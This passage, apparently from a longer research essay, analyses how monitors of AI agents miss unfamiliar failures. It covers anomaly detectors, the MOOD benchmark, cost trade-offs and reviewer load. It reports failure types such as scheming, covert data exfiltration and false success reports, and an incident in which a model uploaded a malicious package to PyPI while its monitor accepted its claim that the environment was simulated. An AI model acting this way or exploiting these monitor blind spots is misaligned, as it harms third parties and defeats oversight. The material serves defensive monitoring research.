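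Prompted monitors can do badly even on failures that researchers have written about for years. The plain yes-or-no prompt in AutoMonitor-Bench asked about "misbehavior" without listing any types, and the miss rates in the table above ranged from 1% to 49%. The models tested were older and mostly small, so the range may be narrower now. Quan and colleagues also found that four of their strongest models were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and a similar collection of agent runs, TRACE, than on the other sources, and their recall was 24.7 to 28.4 points lower. The length, format and mix of failures also differed between these sources, so we can't tell whether unfamiliarity caused the gap.

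The objection is right that miss rates from small classifiers, such as the 70% for a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model, can't be used as estimates for frontier models. But many operators use probes or small classifiers to keep costs down, and the results apply directly to those monitors. Broad knowledge makes it more plausible that a large prompted monitor will catch a new failure type, but it doesn't show how often that will happen.

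Removing a failure type from a prompt doesn't remove it from a large model's original training. To test the model on unseen failure types, testers would need failures that were not in that training. One source is incidents first described after the model's training data ended. Another is invented environments with their own rules, like Kezendirane's, where the exploit exists nowhere else.

They would then run the same monitor on each new type with two prompts, one that describes the failure and one that doesn't, at the same false positive rate. If the two prompts gave about the same recall across many types, the objection would be correct, and withholding types from a prompt would be largely unnecessary. If recall were much higher with the description, the monitor would depend on its developers having foreseen the failure. If recall were low with both prompts, the type would be hard to detect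 for some other reason. People who don't know the labels should also judge the transcripts, to confirm that the new behaviour is harmful.

The number of types matters more here than the number of examples. At 95% confidence, a monitor that did well on three withheld types could still fail on up to 63% of similar types, by the same calculation as for three harmful examples with no misses. To be 95% confident that it would do well on at least 90% of new types, testers would need to see it do well on all of 29 withheld types. This assumes that the 29 are a random sample of future failure types, and nobody knows how to draw such a sample.

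## Adding anomaly detectors to catch unfamiliar failures

A trained classifier's score reflects how closely a transcript resembles known failures. Developers fit an anomaly detector to normal transcripts only, and its score measures how much a new transcript differs from them. In principle, it can catch a failure that nobody has thought of, if that failure makes the text or a model's activations unusual.

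### Mahalanobis distance

One common detector measures how far a transcript's activations lie from those of normal transcripts.

1. Run a language model over many normal transcripts and record its activations at a fixed point, such as the last token in the final layer. Each transcript becomes a list of *d* numbers, **h**.
2. Compute the mean **μ** of these lists and their covariance matrix **Σ**, which holds the variance of each number and how strongly each pair varies together.
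3. For a new transcript, compute the Mahalanobis distance, *D* = √((**h** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**h** − **μ**)).
4. Flag the transcript if *D* exceeds a threshold set on separate normal transcripts.

Suppose there are only two numbers, each with a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is 0.8. Both variances are then 4 and the covariance is 3.2. Transcript A is 2 above the mean on both numbers. Transcript B is 2 above on the first and 2 below on the second. Their distances are

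*D*(A) = √((16 − 25.6 + 16) / 5.76) = 1.05

*D*(B) = √((16 + 25.6 + 16) / 5.76) = 3.16.

A and B are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but B is three times as far as A by this measure because the two numbers normally rise and fall together.

Real distances are much larger. If the activations follow a bell-shaped distribution, a normal transcript's distance is about √*d*, or 60 for a model with 3,584 numbers per token. The threshold must therefore come from data rather than a rule of thumb such as "three standard deviations".

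A full covariance matrix for 3,584 numbers has 6.4 million separate entries, and if there are fewer normal transcripts than numbers, it can't be inverted without adjustment. A diagonal version takes less computation. It ignores the correlations and divides each number's deviation by that number's standard deviation. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this version to the change in activations between layers. The diagonal version gives extra weight to numbers that hardly vary in normal use, but it would give A and B the same distance, 1.41.

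In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) notes that existing detectors can miss a single odd step in an agent run because they average over many steps. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, instead compute a diagonal distance at every step and score the run by the largest. They tested this on 660 runs of a customer-service agent, looking for runs that left the task undone without any error message. The AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.716 for counting the steps. In most of the failed runs, the agent had given up rather than done anything harmful, so the test measures detection of unusual runs more than dangerous ones.

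### Perplexity

The second detector measures how improbable a language model finds the text. Developers usually train the model further on normal transcripts first, so that ordinary text becomes easy to predict. If *p*ₜ is the probability the model gives to token *t*, given everything before it, then the perplexity of *T* tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) Σ log *p*ₜ).

If every token has a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. Higher values mean more surprising text.

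Perplexity is also an average over the whole transcript, so a short anomaly has little effect on it. If a transcript has 990 tokens with a probability of one half and ten with a probability of one in a thousand, its perplexity is 2.13, compared with 2 if every token had a probability of one half. Yet those ten tokens might be the command that sends out a customer's data.

### Combining monitors at the same false positive rate

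Operators would normally run an anomaly detector alongside a classifier. The simplest rule is to flag a transcript when either one fires. If each has a false positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, the pair's rate is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. Loosening a single monitor's threshold would also raise recall, so the fair comparison is between the pair and a single monitor with the same 1.99% false positive rate.

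Comparing a pair of detectors with each one alone can be misleading if the pair is allowed more false positives, as counts published by Naagarajan and Streif show. On an earlier set of runs, with each detector allowed 10% false positives, the activation distance caught 80 of 144 failed runs and a detector based on the run's wording caught 90. Together they caught 108, or 75%, but the pair's false positive rate could be anywhere from 10% to 20%. At 20%, the wording detector alone caught 78.5%. The thresholds were set on only 21 successful runs, so this small difference means little, but the counts are no evidence that the pair is better than the wording detector alone.

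One way to keep the total at α is to give each of *K* monitors a limit of α/*K*. The combined rate then can't exceed α, however the monitors' errors are correlated. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose a less strict version. They first convert each score to a conformal p-value,

*p* = (1 + number of normal examples scoring at least as high) / (1 + number of normal examples).

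If four of 999 normal transcripts score at least as high as the new one, *p* is 0.5%. Converting scores to p-values makes them comparable even when their scales differ. In the simplest case, with two independent scores and α at 1%, the rule flags an example if either p-value is at most 0.5% or both are at most 1%. Scores computed from the same transcript usually aren't independent, and the guarantee then requires adjusted thresholds. The detector needs at least 199 normal transcripts for *p* to be as low as 0.5%.

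The alternative is to add the scores and set one threshold on the sum. This fixes the total false positive rate, but Magesh and colleagues point out that the sum can hide an anomaly. Suppose two scores vary independently around 0 on normal transcripts, with a standard deviation of 1, and both rules have a false positive rate of 1%. If a failure raises one score by 3 and lowers the other by 3, the sum is no higher than usual, so it catches only 1% of cases, while the two-part rule catches about 66%. If a failure raises both scores by 2, the sum catches 69% and the two-part rule 49%. The operator can't know which case will apply to an unforeseen failure.

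### The MOOD benchmark

The Misalignment Out Of Distribution benchmark (MOOD), published in May 2026, tests whether adding anomaly detectors helps a safety classifier with unfamiliar failures. "Out of distribution" means unlike the training data. To control what counted as unfamiliar, its researchers trained their own classifiers on a deliberately restricted set of conversations, then tested them on seven kinds of failure outside that set:

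- jailbreaks, in which the assistant answers a disguised harmful request;
- missing tools, where the assistant makes inappropriate tool calls or misreports the results, for example by announcing that it has created a playlist after the tool returned an error;
- hidden tool calls, such as emailing out the user's data while answering a question about prime numbers;
- insecure code;
- scheming, with a hidden agenda written out in the assistant's reasoning;
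- extreme sycophancy, meaning lavish flattery;
- controlling answers that subtly push the user towards self-defeating behaviour.

The researchers had a language model check that these descriptions fitted the test sets but hardly any of the training data. The separation was weakest for controlling answers, whose description matched 92.8% of their test set and 7.8% of the classifier's training data. The researchers attribute most such training matches to the checking model's mistakes. The classifiers started from pretrained Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models, so the failures are new only relative to the classifiers' safety training.

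The researchers tried four kinds of detector. The first used the Mahalanobis distance, computed from the classifier's own activations, and the second used perplexity. The third used the highest score from an ensemble of five classifiers, because the researchers hoped the classifiers would disagree about unfamiliar cases. For the fourth, they asked an instruction-following model how certain it was about whether the conversation was acceptable.

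They added the classifier's score to a weighted anomaly score and used the largest weight that didn't reduce recall on familiar harm. They didn't use any unfamiliar failures to choose the weight. They set every threshold to flag 1% of familiar, safe conversations, so the combinations couldn't raise recall by flagging more of these than the classifier did. These are the recalls for Gemma 2 9B.

| Test set | Classifier alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
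|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
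| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average without familiar harm | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

In the benchmark's headline result, recall rose from 39% to 45% (the main results give 45.7% for the full combination, and a supplementary table gives 44.8%). The headline averages include the familiar harm, which the classifier already caught. On the seven unfamiliar sets alone, recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%, a lower starting point and a slightly larger gain.

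Jailbreaks account for over 40% of that gain. Recall on the two tool-related sets and on insecure code stayed close to zero, and no method in the main comparison reached 20% on any of the three. Perplexity worked well on flattery, where many words are surprising, and badly on deceptive tool calls, where few are.

The other two detectors helped less. The ensemble averaged 37.1% over all eight sets, below the single classifier, because its five members mostly agreed. Adding the instruction-following model's uncertainty gave 41.2%. The researchers also tried six models of that kind as monitors, asking them to score each conversation against written rules, and five caught nothing at a 1% false positive rate. The coarse scores probably saturated, with too many safe conversations receiving the worst score. These were small models with only general instruction training, so the result is weak evidence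 about how a frontier model with a good monitoring prompt would perform.

The Mahalanobis result depends heavily on which activations the detector uses. Using the last token of the trained classifier added 6.0 points to the overall average. Five other choices, such as averaging over all tokens or using the original pretrained model, added between 0.5 and 1.8 points. The researchers report this comparison only as recall on the test sets. If they used it to choose the last token, the 6.0-point gain is somewhat inflated.

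*Position*, a critique of common anomaly detection methods, suggests why a classifier's activations may be poor at revealing unfamiliar inputs. A classifier trained to distinguish cats from dogs may confidently misclassify an aeroplane, because it did not need to learn features that set aeroplanes apart. In MOOD, however, the trained classifier's activations worked better than the pretrained model's, though they barely helped detect insecure code.

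### Effect of model size

With Qwen2.5, larger models did better and both detectors together helped at every size.

| Model | Classifier alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4% | 40.8% |

The smallest Qwen model with detectors slightly outperformed a classifier about 20 times its size that had none. The detectors add little computation, and the Mahalanobis distance, like a probe, adds almost none. But the gain nearly disappeared on the largest Gemma model. The researchers suspect that their training settings didn't suit it, which is plausible because they used the same settings for every model size. With only two model families tested, and an exception in one of them, the results are weak evidence about far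 larger production models.

### What six points are worth

If 1,000 conversations contained unfamiliar failures in the same mix as MOOD's seven sets, the 9B classifier would catch about 313, while the combination would catch about 392 and miss the other 608. Adding the detectors would reduce the number of misses by roughly a ninth, which is worthwhile if they add little overhead. But an operator who considered the classifier inadequate for unfamiliar failures should consider the combination inadequate too.

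The supplementary results also allow a comparison with the simplest alternative, which is to lower the classifier's threshold.

| False positive rate | Classifier alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33.7% | 35.5% |
| 1% | 38.8% | 44.8% |
| 2% | 44.1% | 50.2% |

Raising the classifier's false positive rate from 1% to 2% adds 5.3 points by itself, about as much as adding the detectors does. If a researcher let either monitor raise an alarm, with each set to a 1% false positive rate, a five-point gain would not show that the detectors helped, because the combined rate could be as high as 2%. At the strictest rate, the detectors added only 1.8 points, which is discouraging for operators with a lot of traffic, who may need rates far below 0.5%.

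Training on more varied failures gave higher average recall than adding anomaly detectors. In a version of the withheld-type test, the researchers trained a classifier on the original data plus six of the seven unfamiliar sets and tested it on the seventh. Average recall for Gemma 2 9B was 52%, compared with 39% for the original classifier with both detectors. The extra training also gave higher average recall for all five other models.

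The researchers are cautious about this approach because the test sets resemble one another, and some of the gain could come from that similarity. To check, they trained six classifiers, each with one extra set, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it. On most sets this did about as well as one classifier trained on everything. But each of the six was allowed a 1% false positive rate, so their combined rate could be as high as 6%, which makes the comparison unfair to the single classifier. Even so, the single classifier's recall on insecure code was only 1.9%. Varied training data helps with some new failures but very little with others, and an operator can also add anomaly detectors to the better-trained classifier.

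### Unusual but harmless, harmful but ordinary

MOOD also includes harmless conversations in Swahili, which is rare in the training data. The classifier alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% with perplexity added, 98.4% with the Mahalanobis distance added, and 97.8% with both.

The 1% false positive rate therefore holds only for familiar benign conversations. If one benign conversation in a hundred were as unfamiliar as the Swahili ones, the full combination's overall false positive rate would be about 2%. At that rate, the classifier alone would catch nearly as much as the combination, so the detectors would lose most of their advantage.

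This problem was easy to fix. After the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's normal data, the detector and classifier together flagged 7.6% of harmless Swahili conversations, with no loss of recall. An operator can do the same for each new kind of harmless activity that reviewers identify, but new customers, tools and projects will keep producing more.

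Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, warn that excellent results at spotting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety. They argue that testers should measure whether a monitor rejects a model's errors, whether or not the input is new. MOOD's recall figures meet the equivalent standard because they count harmful conversations, not just unusual ones. Measuring only how well a detector separates new data from old would not show an operator whether it catches failures.

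Harmful output can also look entirely normal. One of MOOD's insecure-code examples, a short function that deletes a repair record, puts the user's input straight into a database command. This is a serious vulnerability, but programmers often write code this way. Failed agent runs can look normal too. When Naagarajan and Streif restricted their test to failed runs with no tool errors, the AUROC of their distance fell to 0.624, with an interval of 0.52 to 0.72.

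The "normal" data may contain failures too. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that neural networks in general get some of their own training examples wrong, so a familiar input does not guarantee a correct output. Occasional failures in the reference data may do little damage. Naagarajan and Streif mixed in failed runs until they made up 30% of the data, and the AUROC of the activation distance hardly changed (0.842 before, 0.849 after). They attribute this to most steps in a failed run being normal. But if a bad habit appears in nearly every run, the detector would learn it as normal.

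### When normal behaviour changes

An anomaly detector goes out of date when the agent or its users change. When Naagarajan and Streif changed only how randomly their agent chose its words, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.818 to 0.793. Fitting the detector to the agent's new successful runs brought it back to 0.814. In a separate comparison, they replaced GPT-4o with an open model as the simulated customer. The wording detector's AUROC dropped from 0.805 to 0.547, close to chance, while the activation distance remained effective.

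If developers replace the agent altogether, they must refit any detector that reads the agent's own activations, as a probe does. A detector that uses a separate model to read the transcripts, as in MOOD, will still run, but it may flag the new agent's harmless style as an anomaly.

Operators can watch for such changes without labels. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) presents a method that tracks the distribution of a classifier's recent scores and raises an alarm when it shifts too far. The paper also tests automatically readjusting the system after an alarm, but this often failed.

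Refitting the detector on a new agent's runs is risky because any new misbehaviour would enter the reference data as normal, so reviewers should check the runs first. They need not check many to fit a diagonal distance. In Naagarajan and Streif's test, the AUROC stayed above 0.8 with as few as five successful runs in the reference data. Setting a threshold for a 1% false positive rate still takes hundreds of benign runs, and estimating a full covariance matrix may take thousands.

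## Why a miss on an unseen failure type costs more than a false alarm

Anomaly detectors catch some extra unfamiliar failures, but they also flag harmless activity just because it is new. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each error does. A false alarm usually wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, while a missed failure of a type nobody anticipated can recur for months before anyone notices.

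### What happens after each error

When a monitor flags a harmless run, a reviewer reads it, finds nothing wrong and moves on. The developers gain a labelled benign example, which they can use to prevent the same false alarm, as MOOD did with 20 Swahili conversations.

When a monitor misses a harmful run, nobody reads the transcript, so the harm continues and the developers gain no example to train on. In the operator's records, the run looks the same as a harmless one.

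The difference between a miss and a false alarm is clearest when a monitor checks actions before the agent takes them. In *ScopeJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) tested language-model monitors that accept or reject each tool call by agents doing penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems). A false alarm makes the agent try something else or brings in a human. A miss lets the agent act outside its authorised scope, and the harm falls on a third party. Caldwell and colleagues therefore recommend a separate configuration with higher recall for high-stakes work.

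A monitor that reads transcripts after a run can't undo the harm already done, so a miss adds only the harm that a flag would have prevented, such as further use of a leaked password or the same failure in later runs. For a new failure type, most of that harm may come from later runs.

Some false alarms don't reach a reviewer either. Claude Code's monitor blocks commands automatically, so a wrong block may go unnoticed unless the user complains.

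### One blind spot, many misses

Suppose two monitors are tested on 20 runs of each of ten failure types. Monitor A has a 90% chance of catching each run, independently of the others. Monitor B always catches nine of the types and never catches the tenth. A would miss about 20 of the 200 runs and B would miss exactly 20, so both would have an average recall of about 90%.

A would miss about two runs of each type. After 20 runs of any one type, the chance that A had raised no alarm would be 0.1²⁰, effectively zero, so an operator using A would learn about every type almost as soon as it appeared. B would miss all 20 runs of the tenth type and the next thousand too, so its operator might never learn that the type existed.

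If a monitor has recall *r* on a failure type and catches each run with that failure independently, the chance of no alarm in *n* such runs is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. On average, the monitor misses (1 − *r*)/*r* runs before its first catch.

| Recall on the type | Chance of no alarm in 20 runs | Average misses before the first catch |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Effectively zero | 0.11 |
| 50% | One in a million | 1 |
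| 10% | 12% | 9 |
| 1% | 82% | 99 |
| 0% | 100% | No catch, ever |

Raising recall on a failure type from 50% to 90% prevents, on average, about one miss before the operator discovers the type, while raising it from 1% to 10% prevents 90. Modest recall on every type is therefore better for discovering new ones than perfect recall on most types and none on the rest.

The independence assumption may not hold. A recall of 10% could also mean that the monitor always catches one variant of the failure and never catches nine others. If an agent kept repeating one of those nine, the operator would get no alarm.

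Software engineers have studied the same problem in systems that run several versions of a program, so that one version can cover for another's faults. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modelled why independently written versions fail together more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, and many versions fail on the hard ones. The same calculation applies to one monitor reading many runs. If *q* is the miss rate on a randomly chosen failure type, the chance of missing two runs of that type is

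average of *q*² = (average of *q*)² + variance of *q*.

For monitor A, every *q* is 0.1, so the variance is zero and the chance is 1%. For monitor B, the variance is 0.09 and the chance is 10%. A test that reports only the average miss rate leaves out the variance.

Real monitors can come close to monitor B. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested a method that reruns an agent and compares the runs to find data leaks. To save resources, the method compares only selected parts of each run. It detected 99.7% of leaks in the channel it examined but only 1.4% of leaks in another. If detections were independent, 20 leaks through the second channel would have a 25% chance of triggering at least one alarm.

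A broader comparison caught 90.4% of those leaks, but it also flagged 75.7% of clean traffic. If one run in 1,000 contained a leak, only about 0.12% of its flags would be correct, hardly better than choosing runs at random. Catching the leaks this way would mean reviewing about three quarters of the agent's runs.

### The expected-cost rule

Operators who can put a price on both errors can calculate a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a run is harmful given its score, *R* the cost of a review and *M* the harm that a flag would avoid. Flagging the run costs *R* whether or not it is harmful. Leaving it alone costs nothing if it is benign and *M* if it is harmful, which is *pM* on average. Flagging is cheaper when *R* is less than *pM*, so the operator should flag the run when

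*p* > *R*/*M*.

This is a special case of choosing the action with the lowest expected cost, the rule given in Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). In Elkan's example, a bank that refuses a loan has the same cash flow whether or not the applicant would have repaid. Similarly, a review takes a reviewer's time whatever the reviewer finds. If an operator counts the review cost only for benign runs, the threshold becomes *R*/(*R* + *M*), which is almost the same when a miss costs far more than a review.

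*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) works through a scenario in which 2% of a model's answers contain an error, a missed error costs $50 and a false alarm costs $0.42. At those costs, the rule is to flag any answer with more than a 0.84% chance of being wrong, or about one in 119.

Even when misses are expensive, a loose threshold is unnecessary if a strict one already catches nearly every error. The cheapest monitor in that scenario used a strict threshold on one feature of the model's activations. It caught 99% of the errors with almost no false alarms and cut the expected cost per 1,000 queries from $1,000 to $8.96. Adding a second, noisier monitor cost more than it saved.

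The rule assumes that there are enough reviewers, and that they recognise every harmful run they read and can then prevent the loss. It also needs accurate probabilities. Perello Nieto's *Introduction to Optimal Decision Making* notes that users can substitute estimates for the true probabilities, and that the standard version assumes every miss causes the same loss. But an agent that can change a company's live database could do far more damage than one confined to a test environment, so operators can use a larger *M*, and therefore a lower threshold, for the first agent.

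The probabilities also have to match the base rate in deployment. A monitor developed on equal numbers of harmful and benign runs might give a run a 90% probability of being harmful. If only one run in 1,000 is harmful in deployment, the correct probability is 0.89%, barely above the 0.84% threshold. Elkan proves the general version of this correction, but it assumes that only the base rate changes, and a new failure type also changes what harmful runs look like.

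The rule also treats each run separately, but if catching the first run of a new type would let the operator prevent 50 repeats, *M* should include the cost of those repeats. In the scenario above, *M* would rise from $50 to $2,550 and the threshold would fall to about one in 6,000. Counting repeats can make a flag on a new type worth far more than a flag on a familiar one.

### When the score is uninformative

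A lower threshold is useful only if the monitor gives runs with a new type of failure higher scores than benign runs. Suppose one run in 10,000 contains the new type and the monitor scores those runs exactly as it scores benign ones. The probability that a run contains the new type is then one in 10,000 at every score.

That is below both thresholds in the scenario above, so the rule would never flag a run because of the new type. If a miss were more than 10,000 times as bad as a review, the rule would flag every run. The score doesn't help the operator choose which runs to read in either case.

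Among 100,000 runs, ten would contain the new failure type. At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor would flag about 1,000 benign runs and, on average, 0.1 of the ten. At 5%, it would flag about 4,000 more benign runs and catch an average of 0.5 of the ten. Each extra catch would take about 10,000 extra reviews, the same as reviewing runs at random.

Reviewers who read runs at random would eventually find the new failure type, but not if they relied on a monitor that gives every such run the same low score. Some monitors do worse than chance on new types, as Kumar's deception probes did, and lowering the threshold on those monitors sends reviewers mostly to runs without the failure.

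The operator would probably not see this problem in the monitor's probabilities. A monitor can be perfectly calibrated on known failures, so that 1% of the runs it rates at 1% are harmful, and still give a new type of failure a probability close to zero. The operator would then apply the expected-cost rule correctly but make the wrong decision.

Missing a new failure type can be expensive even when that type is uncommon. In the $50 scenario, 1,000 queries produce about 20 errors. If two of those errors were of a type the monitor never caught, the expected cost would rise from about $9 to about $108.

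### A miss in Anthropic's incident review

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined cases where its models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

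Anthropic later ran its current monitors on the transcripts to see whether they would have caught the incidents. Its offline monitoring, which reviews runs after the fact, flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident, and Anthropic concluded that this monitoring would probably have missed the incident. The agent had written in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true.

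The monitor's errors were strongly correlated within this run. If it had caught each harmful action independently with 50% probability, the chance of missing ten in a row would have been about one in 1,000. But it relied on the same false premise each time, so judging many actions did little to improve its chance of catching the incident.

The incident is weaker evidence about entirely new failure types. Anthropic doesn't consider the behaviour a new kind of misalignment, because it had seen milder versions before. But its testing before release had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and had no permitted solution. The incident therefore shows that a monitor can miss a known kind of failure in an unfamiliar situation, though it is only one run.

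Anthropic also tested the monitor from Claude Code's auto mode, which receives different input and instructions.

| Model in the incident | Offline monitoring | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions | Would have blocked 66% of actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions | Would have blocked 55% of actions |
| Internal research model | Would have flagged the incident | Would have blocked 7% of actions |

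Each monitor did badly on an incident that the other would have caught, which is encouraging for operators who use more than one. However, Anthropic thinks the offline monitor would probably have missed the third incident if the agent hadn't written about the harm it caused.

A second monitor is most useful when it misses different failures from the first. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model and shows that developing software versions by different methods makes them less likely to fail together. A second language model from another company may not differ enough from the first. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors became more similar as their capabilities improved.

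Simple classifiers may do better than language-model monitors. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that claim to have finished a task when they haven't. Classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many of these cases as the best language-model monitor, with the same number of human reviews. But developers had to calibrate these classifiers for each domain, so the result is better evidence that they can cover a known blind spot than that they can find an unknown one.

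### When false alarms cost more

Many misses are minor. An agent may leave a temporary file behind or make a harmless change without permission, and a review might take more effort than the damage justifies. Under the expected-cost rule, if *M* is less than *R*, a flag is not justified at any probability.

But the operator doesn't know in advance how much damage an unseen type will do. Suppose 99% of misses cost $10 each and 1% cost $100,000. The average miss then costs about $1,010, almost all of it from the rare severe cases. The objection is right when something else limits the worst case, for instance if the agent works only on copies of files and can't reach the internet. It is much weaker for an agent that has passwords to live systems.

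Even if one miss does more harm than one false alarm, false alarms can still do more harm in total. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, Kimi K3 would raise about 170 false alarms for every miss, so the misses would do more harm in total only if each one did more than about 170 times as much harm as a false alarm.

To decide between two monitors, an operator can compare the extra catches with the extra false alarms. If the more sensitive monitor has a recall higher by Δ*r* and a false positive rate higher by Δ*f*, it is worth using when

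cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm > (1 − π)/π × Δ*f*/Δ*r*,

where π is the base rate. *The More the Better?* (2026) makes this comparison for AI systems that look for defects in financial memos. At the high defect rate in its test, a team of agents was cheaper than a single agent once a miss cost more than 0.4 to 1.3 false alarms. If only 1% to 5% of the items had defects, the break-even ratio would be roughly 10 to 60 times higher.

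At a defect rate of 2%, the team was never the cheapest option tested, even when a miss cost 200 times as much as a false alarm. The calculation is exploratory and probably overstates the team's cost. Still, it is a good reason not to pay for extra recall on rare failures merely because misses are expensive.

Operators may also learn of repeated failures without the monitor, for example through a customer complaint, an unexpectedly high bill or another company noticing an attack. If these other routes reveal half of all runs with some failure type, an average of one such run will go undiscovered before the operator finds out, even if the monitor's recall on that type is zero. If they reveal one run in 100, the average is 99, as in the table for monitors. A monitor's blind spot therefore does less harm when failures have quick, visible effects that people can trace back to the agent.

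The Anthropic incidents support both sides. PyPI removed the malicious package in less than an hour, so an outside safeguard limited the damage. But according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, Anthropic began searching its old runs only after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. It didn't find another incident, from January, until August because its first search had overlooked some transcripts. Failures such as false claims of success can also stay hidden, because the agent's report gives the user no reason to check.

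The most serious objection is that false alarms can themselves cause misses. Caldwell and colleagues note that people soon start approving permission requests without understanding them. If *r* is the monitor's recall and *v* is the chance that a reviewer recognises a harmful run once the monitor flags it, then

recall of the whole system = *r* × *v*.

Suppose a lower threshold raises the monitor's recall from 80% to 90%, but the extra false alarms reduce the share of flagged harmful runs that reviewers recognise from 95% to 80%. The recall of the whole system then falls from 76% to 72%. To break even, reviewers would have to recognise about 84% of the flagged harmful runs. Reviewers are probably most likely to miss new failure types, because a tired reviewer who is looking for familiar problems can easily dismiss an unfamiliar one.

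When a miss could cause severe harm, accepting more false alarms is reasonable if the monitor's score responds even weakly to the new failure type and reviewers have time to spare. If the score doesn't respond, lowering the threshold uses up reviewers' attention, catches almost no more failures of that type, and makes reviewers less likely to recognise the known failures the monitor flags. They would do better to use that time reading randomly chosen runs or reviewing flags from a monitor that misses different kinds of failure.

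## Reviewer time and the cost of monitoring

An operator can't send reviewers more transcripts than they have time to read, however much harm a miss does. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, operators set the false positive rate to fit their review capacity rather than aiming for a particular precision. They therefore need to know how much reading a given false positive rate would create.

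### From a false positive rate to a number of reviewers

Let *N* be the number of runs per day and *t* the time one review takes. With π, *r* and *f* again standing for the base rate, recall and false positive rate,

daily review load = *N* × (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*) × *t*.

The part in brackets is the share of all runs that the monitor flags.

In a hypothetical deployment with one million runs a day, 100 of them harmful, a monitor with Kimi K3's recall of 85.8% and false positive rate of 2.4% would flag about 86 harmful runs and 23,998 benign ones. At ten minutes each, reading these roughly 24,000 runs would take about 4,000 hours, a full day's work for 500 people. Nearly all of that time would go on false alarms, so the load would fall by less than half a percent if the agents stopped causing harm.

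A team of twenty could read 960 transcripts in an eight-hour day. If 86 of those are harmful, the team has time to review 874 false alarms from the 999,900 benign runs. The false positive rate would therefore have to be no higher than about 0.09%, roughly 1/27 of the rate in the Kimi K3 test.

Researchers who study monitoring often assume more reviewers than that. The benchmark paper cites a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues in which people could audit 2% of runs. In the invented deployment, that would mean 20,000 reviews a day and more than 400 reviewers. The load at OpenAI appears to have been far lower. IT Brief UK reported roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts over five months, or about seven a day. At ten minutes each, one person could read a day's alerts in little more than an hour.

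Reviewers have far more work if the monitor judges every action separately. At a false positive rate of 1%, a million runs a day with 50 actions each would produce about 500,000 false alarms daily.

Running several monitors at once can also create more work than the operator planned for. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, uses seven detectors. Setting each to a false positive rate of 10% would send 47% of cases to review. If their errors were independent, the figure would be 52%, so the errors overlap only slightly. The developers therefore set a single limit on the combined score.

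An overall limit can still leave one group of users with most of the false alarms. Suppose a tenth of the runs are security work with a false positive rate of 0.6%, and the rest have a rate of 0.03%. The overall rate is 0.087%, which twenty reviewers could handle, but security work produces more than two thirds of the false alarms. Gao suggests either applying the limit to the worst group or giving each group its own limit in advance. Both require enough labelled runs from every group, which Gao's data lacked.

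### Recall at the threshold reviewers can afford

Recall will fall below 85.8% at a threshold strict enough for a false positive rate of 0.09%, but there is no general rule for how far. In MOOD, halving the false positive rate from 1% to 0.5% reduced the 9B classifier's recall from 38.8% to 33.7%.

Testers therefore have to measure recall again at the new threshold. They can't use the benign half of the Kimi K3 test to set that threshold, because it has only 547 runs, and a false-alarm rate of 0.09% would produce about 0.5 false alarms on average.

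The new recall also determines the cost per harmful run found:

cost per harmful run found = *t* × flags / harmful runs flagged = *t* / precision.

This assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful run they read. If they recognise only a share *v*, the reviewer time per harmful run found is *t* / (precision × *v*). The table shows the time per harmful run found when each review takes ten minutes, for several assumed values of recall at the stricter threshold.

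| How the operator selects runs | Recall | Reviews per day | Review time per harmful run found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor, false positive rate 2.4% | 85.8% | 24,083 | 47 hours |
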